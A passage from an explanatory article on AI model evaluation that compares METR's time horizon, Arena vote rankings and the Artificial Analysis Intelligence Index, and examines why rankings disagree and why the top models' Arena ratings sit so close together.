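Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The formula is nearly the same as Bradley-Terry, with the task in place of an opponent. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, it should complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

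METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long skilled people need for them rather than how long the model runs. People can understand a horizon of one hour without knowing any other model's score. The best model had a horizon of about one hour when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and horizons have grown many times over since. Most of the tasks involve software, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean better conversation or prose.

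### The rankings of November 2026

In the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家's copy of Arena's text ranking had Muse Wonder at 1511 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1507. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the two models were effectively level. But Opus scored 58 on the Intelligence Index and Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

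This apparent disagreement may reflect different reasoning settings. Muse Wonder ran at Max on both the index and Arena's text board, while Opus ran at Max on the index but at High on Arena. Opus scores 35 on the index at its low setting. Its score at High is probably between 35 and 58, and may be close to Muse Wonder's.

Claude Fable 5.2 allows a fairer comparison because both rankings include it at Max. It scores 65 on the index, 21 points more than Muse Wonder, but in late November it was 10 points behind Muse Wonder on Arena's text board, with a margin of error of about 10 points on that difference. So voters liked it, at best, about as much as Muse Wonder.

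The table compares models at the same setting on the index and on Arena, though Artificial Analysis doesn't state the setting for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The index score for Muse Spark comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. The Arena scores are from mid-November, except Fable's, which is from two weeks later.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Arena, text | Arena, web development |
|---|---|---|---|
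| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 65 | 1502 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 58 | – | 1815 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 57 | – | 1764 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 55 | – | 1743 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 50 | 1522 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 46 | 1485 | 1687 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 44 | 1511 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 37 | 1497 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | 32 | 1482 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) | 32 | – | 1664 |

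The five models with web development scores rank in the same order on that board as on the index, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. For the six with text scores, the rank correlation with the index is 0.60, which could easily arise by chance in so small a group. The main exceptions are Fable and Kimi, which both do much worse on the text board than their index scores would suggest.

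People vote on both boards, so voting alone can't explain the disagreement. The tasks are a more likely reason. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, and someone judging a website can click on it to see whether it works.

Arena's agent board, which scores working sessions, comes closer to measuring actual use. Fable 5.2 at Max led that board with a net improvement of 30.5%, compared with 16.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On the text board, Carbon led the same version of Fable by 25 points.

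### Where votes and tests agree

Vote rankings agree most closely with tests that imitate voting, such as Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 23 models with Arena's and found rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the version of Arena-Hard and whether it was combined with a test of instruction following. These correlations are high, but lower than Arena-Hard's developers first reported.

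*RSI Arena* collected its own human votes on ten models and compared them with a wider range of tests:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, judged by AI | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, judged by AI | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

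With only ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 to rule out chance. The competition mathematics results therefore show no clear relationship, rather than a negative one. *RSI Arena* suggests that a model can do better on such tests by reasoning longer before giving a short answer, whereas voters prefer complete and detailed answers. In its data, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes.

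AI judges don't always agree with people, even about chat. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), an AI judge compared every model with one fixed opponent. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.48 with Arena's, so they put about 74% of pairs in the same order. They agreed much more closely, with a τ of 0.90, with a ranking in which the AI judge compared all the pairs. Using one opponent therefore explains little of the disagreement with human voters.

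Some of the evidence comes from very few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test for AI systems that research questions on the web, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena's search board. Two fixed tests of the same skill correlated negatively with the board. Two rankings of six models that differ only by a swap of two neighbours also have a correlation of 0.94, so the study probably compared only about six models. Including a few different models could change all three results.

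Agreement on an overall ranking can also hide differences between skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) estimated eight underlying skills from test results and found that their average tracked the Arena scores of 13 models, but individual skills often did not. Understanding long documents, for instance, helped a model on Arena only with the few prompts that called for it. A company that needs a model to read contracts would learn more from a test of that skill than from the Arena ranking.

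### Why the top models are so close

In mid-November the top ten models were within 29 points of each other on Arena's text board, but 134 points apart on its web development board. Ties and careless votes explain only part of the difference. If about 27% of the text board's votes have no winner, as in Jung and colleagues' data, counting only decisive votes would widen the 29-point range to about 40. If a fifth of the remaining votes were random, removing them would widen it further, to about 50.

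The models might also simply be about equally good. Many come from the same few companies, which use similar methods and compete for the same users. But a new version can improve greatly on one board and barely on another. The table compares two versions of Claude Opus with Kimi K3 (Max), using IT之家's tables for early September and mid-November.

| Board | Opus 5's lead in September | Opus 5.5's lead in November |
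|---|---|---|
| Text (High) | 4 | 20 |
| Web development (Max) | 14 | 157 |

Opus's expected score against Kimi rose from 52% to 71% on the web development board, and from just over 50% to 53% on the text board.

Easy prompts can hide a large drop in errors. Suppose model A answers 99% of questions correctly and model B 98%, and their mistakes are independent. Voters pick the correct answer when only one model is right and split evenly otherwise. A makes half as many mistakes as B but leads by only about 3 rating points. On harder questions, where A gets 90% right and B 80%, A still makes half as many mistakes but leads by about 35 points.

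That assumes voters always recognise the right answer. If they recognise it 74% of the time, the rate Jung and colleagues found in mathematics, A's lead on the harder questions drops from 35 points to 17. Harder prompts therefore separate models better only if voters can judge the answers.

Arena's coding category, which covers coding questions asked in ordinary chats, supports this explanation. In early September, its top ten models were within 19 points of each other, while the top ten in web development were 172 points apart. The two lists contained different models, but four models with scores in both categories spanned 31 points in coding and 65 in web development. Both categories involve coding, but a website has more parts that can go wrong, and voters can see many of the faults.

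The most likely explanation for the narrow rating gaps between the best models is that many chat prompts are too easy to separate them, and voters can't tell which answer is better on some of the harder ones. Ties and careless voting shrink the gaps further.

### What preference can measure

Votes can reflect differences that don't affect scores on a test with an answer key, so a low correlation with mathematics tests doesn't make the votes wrong. For example, two explanations of a mortgage may both be correct and receive full marks on such a test, but a reader may understand only one of them and vote for that one.

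Preference is therefore worth measuring separately. Chen and colleagues point out that Arena's blind votes measure it for many of the same fixed models over months. Artificial Analysis calls its index more useful than any other overall comparison but warns that the index may not apply to every use.

Arena's votes can be evidence that people preferred a new model's answers to an old one's on the prompts they chose, or that an improvement made little difference to them. In mid-November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the much older Opus 4.6 by only 4 points on the text board, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that Arena's voters hardly preferred the newer model in ordinary chat, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's models had stopped improving.
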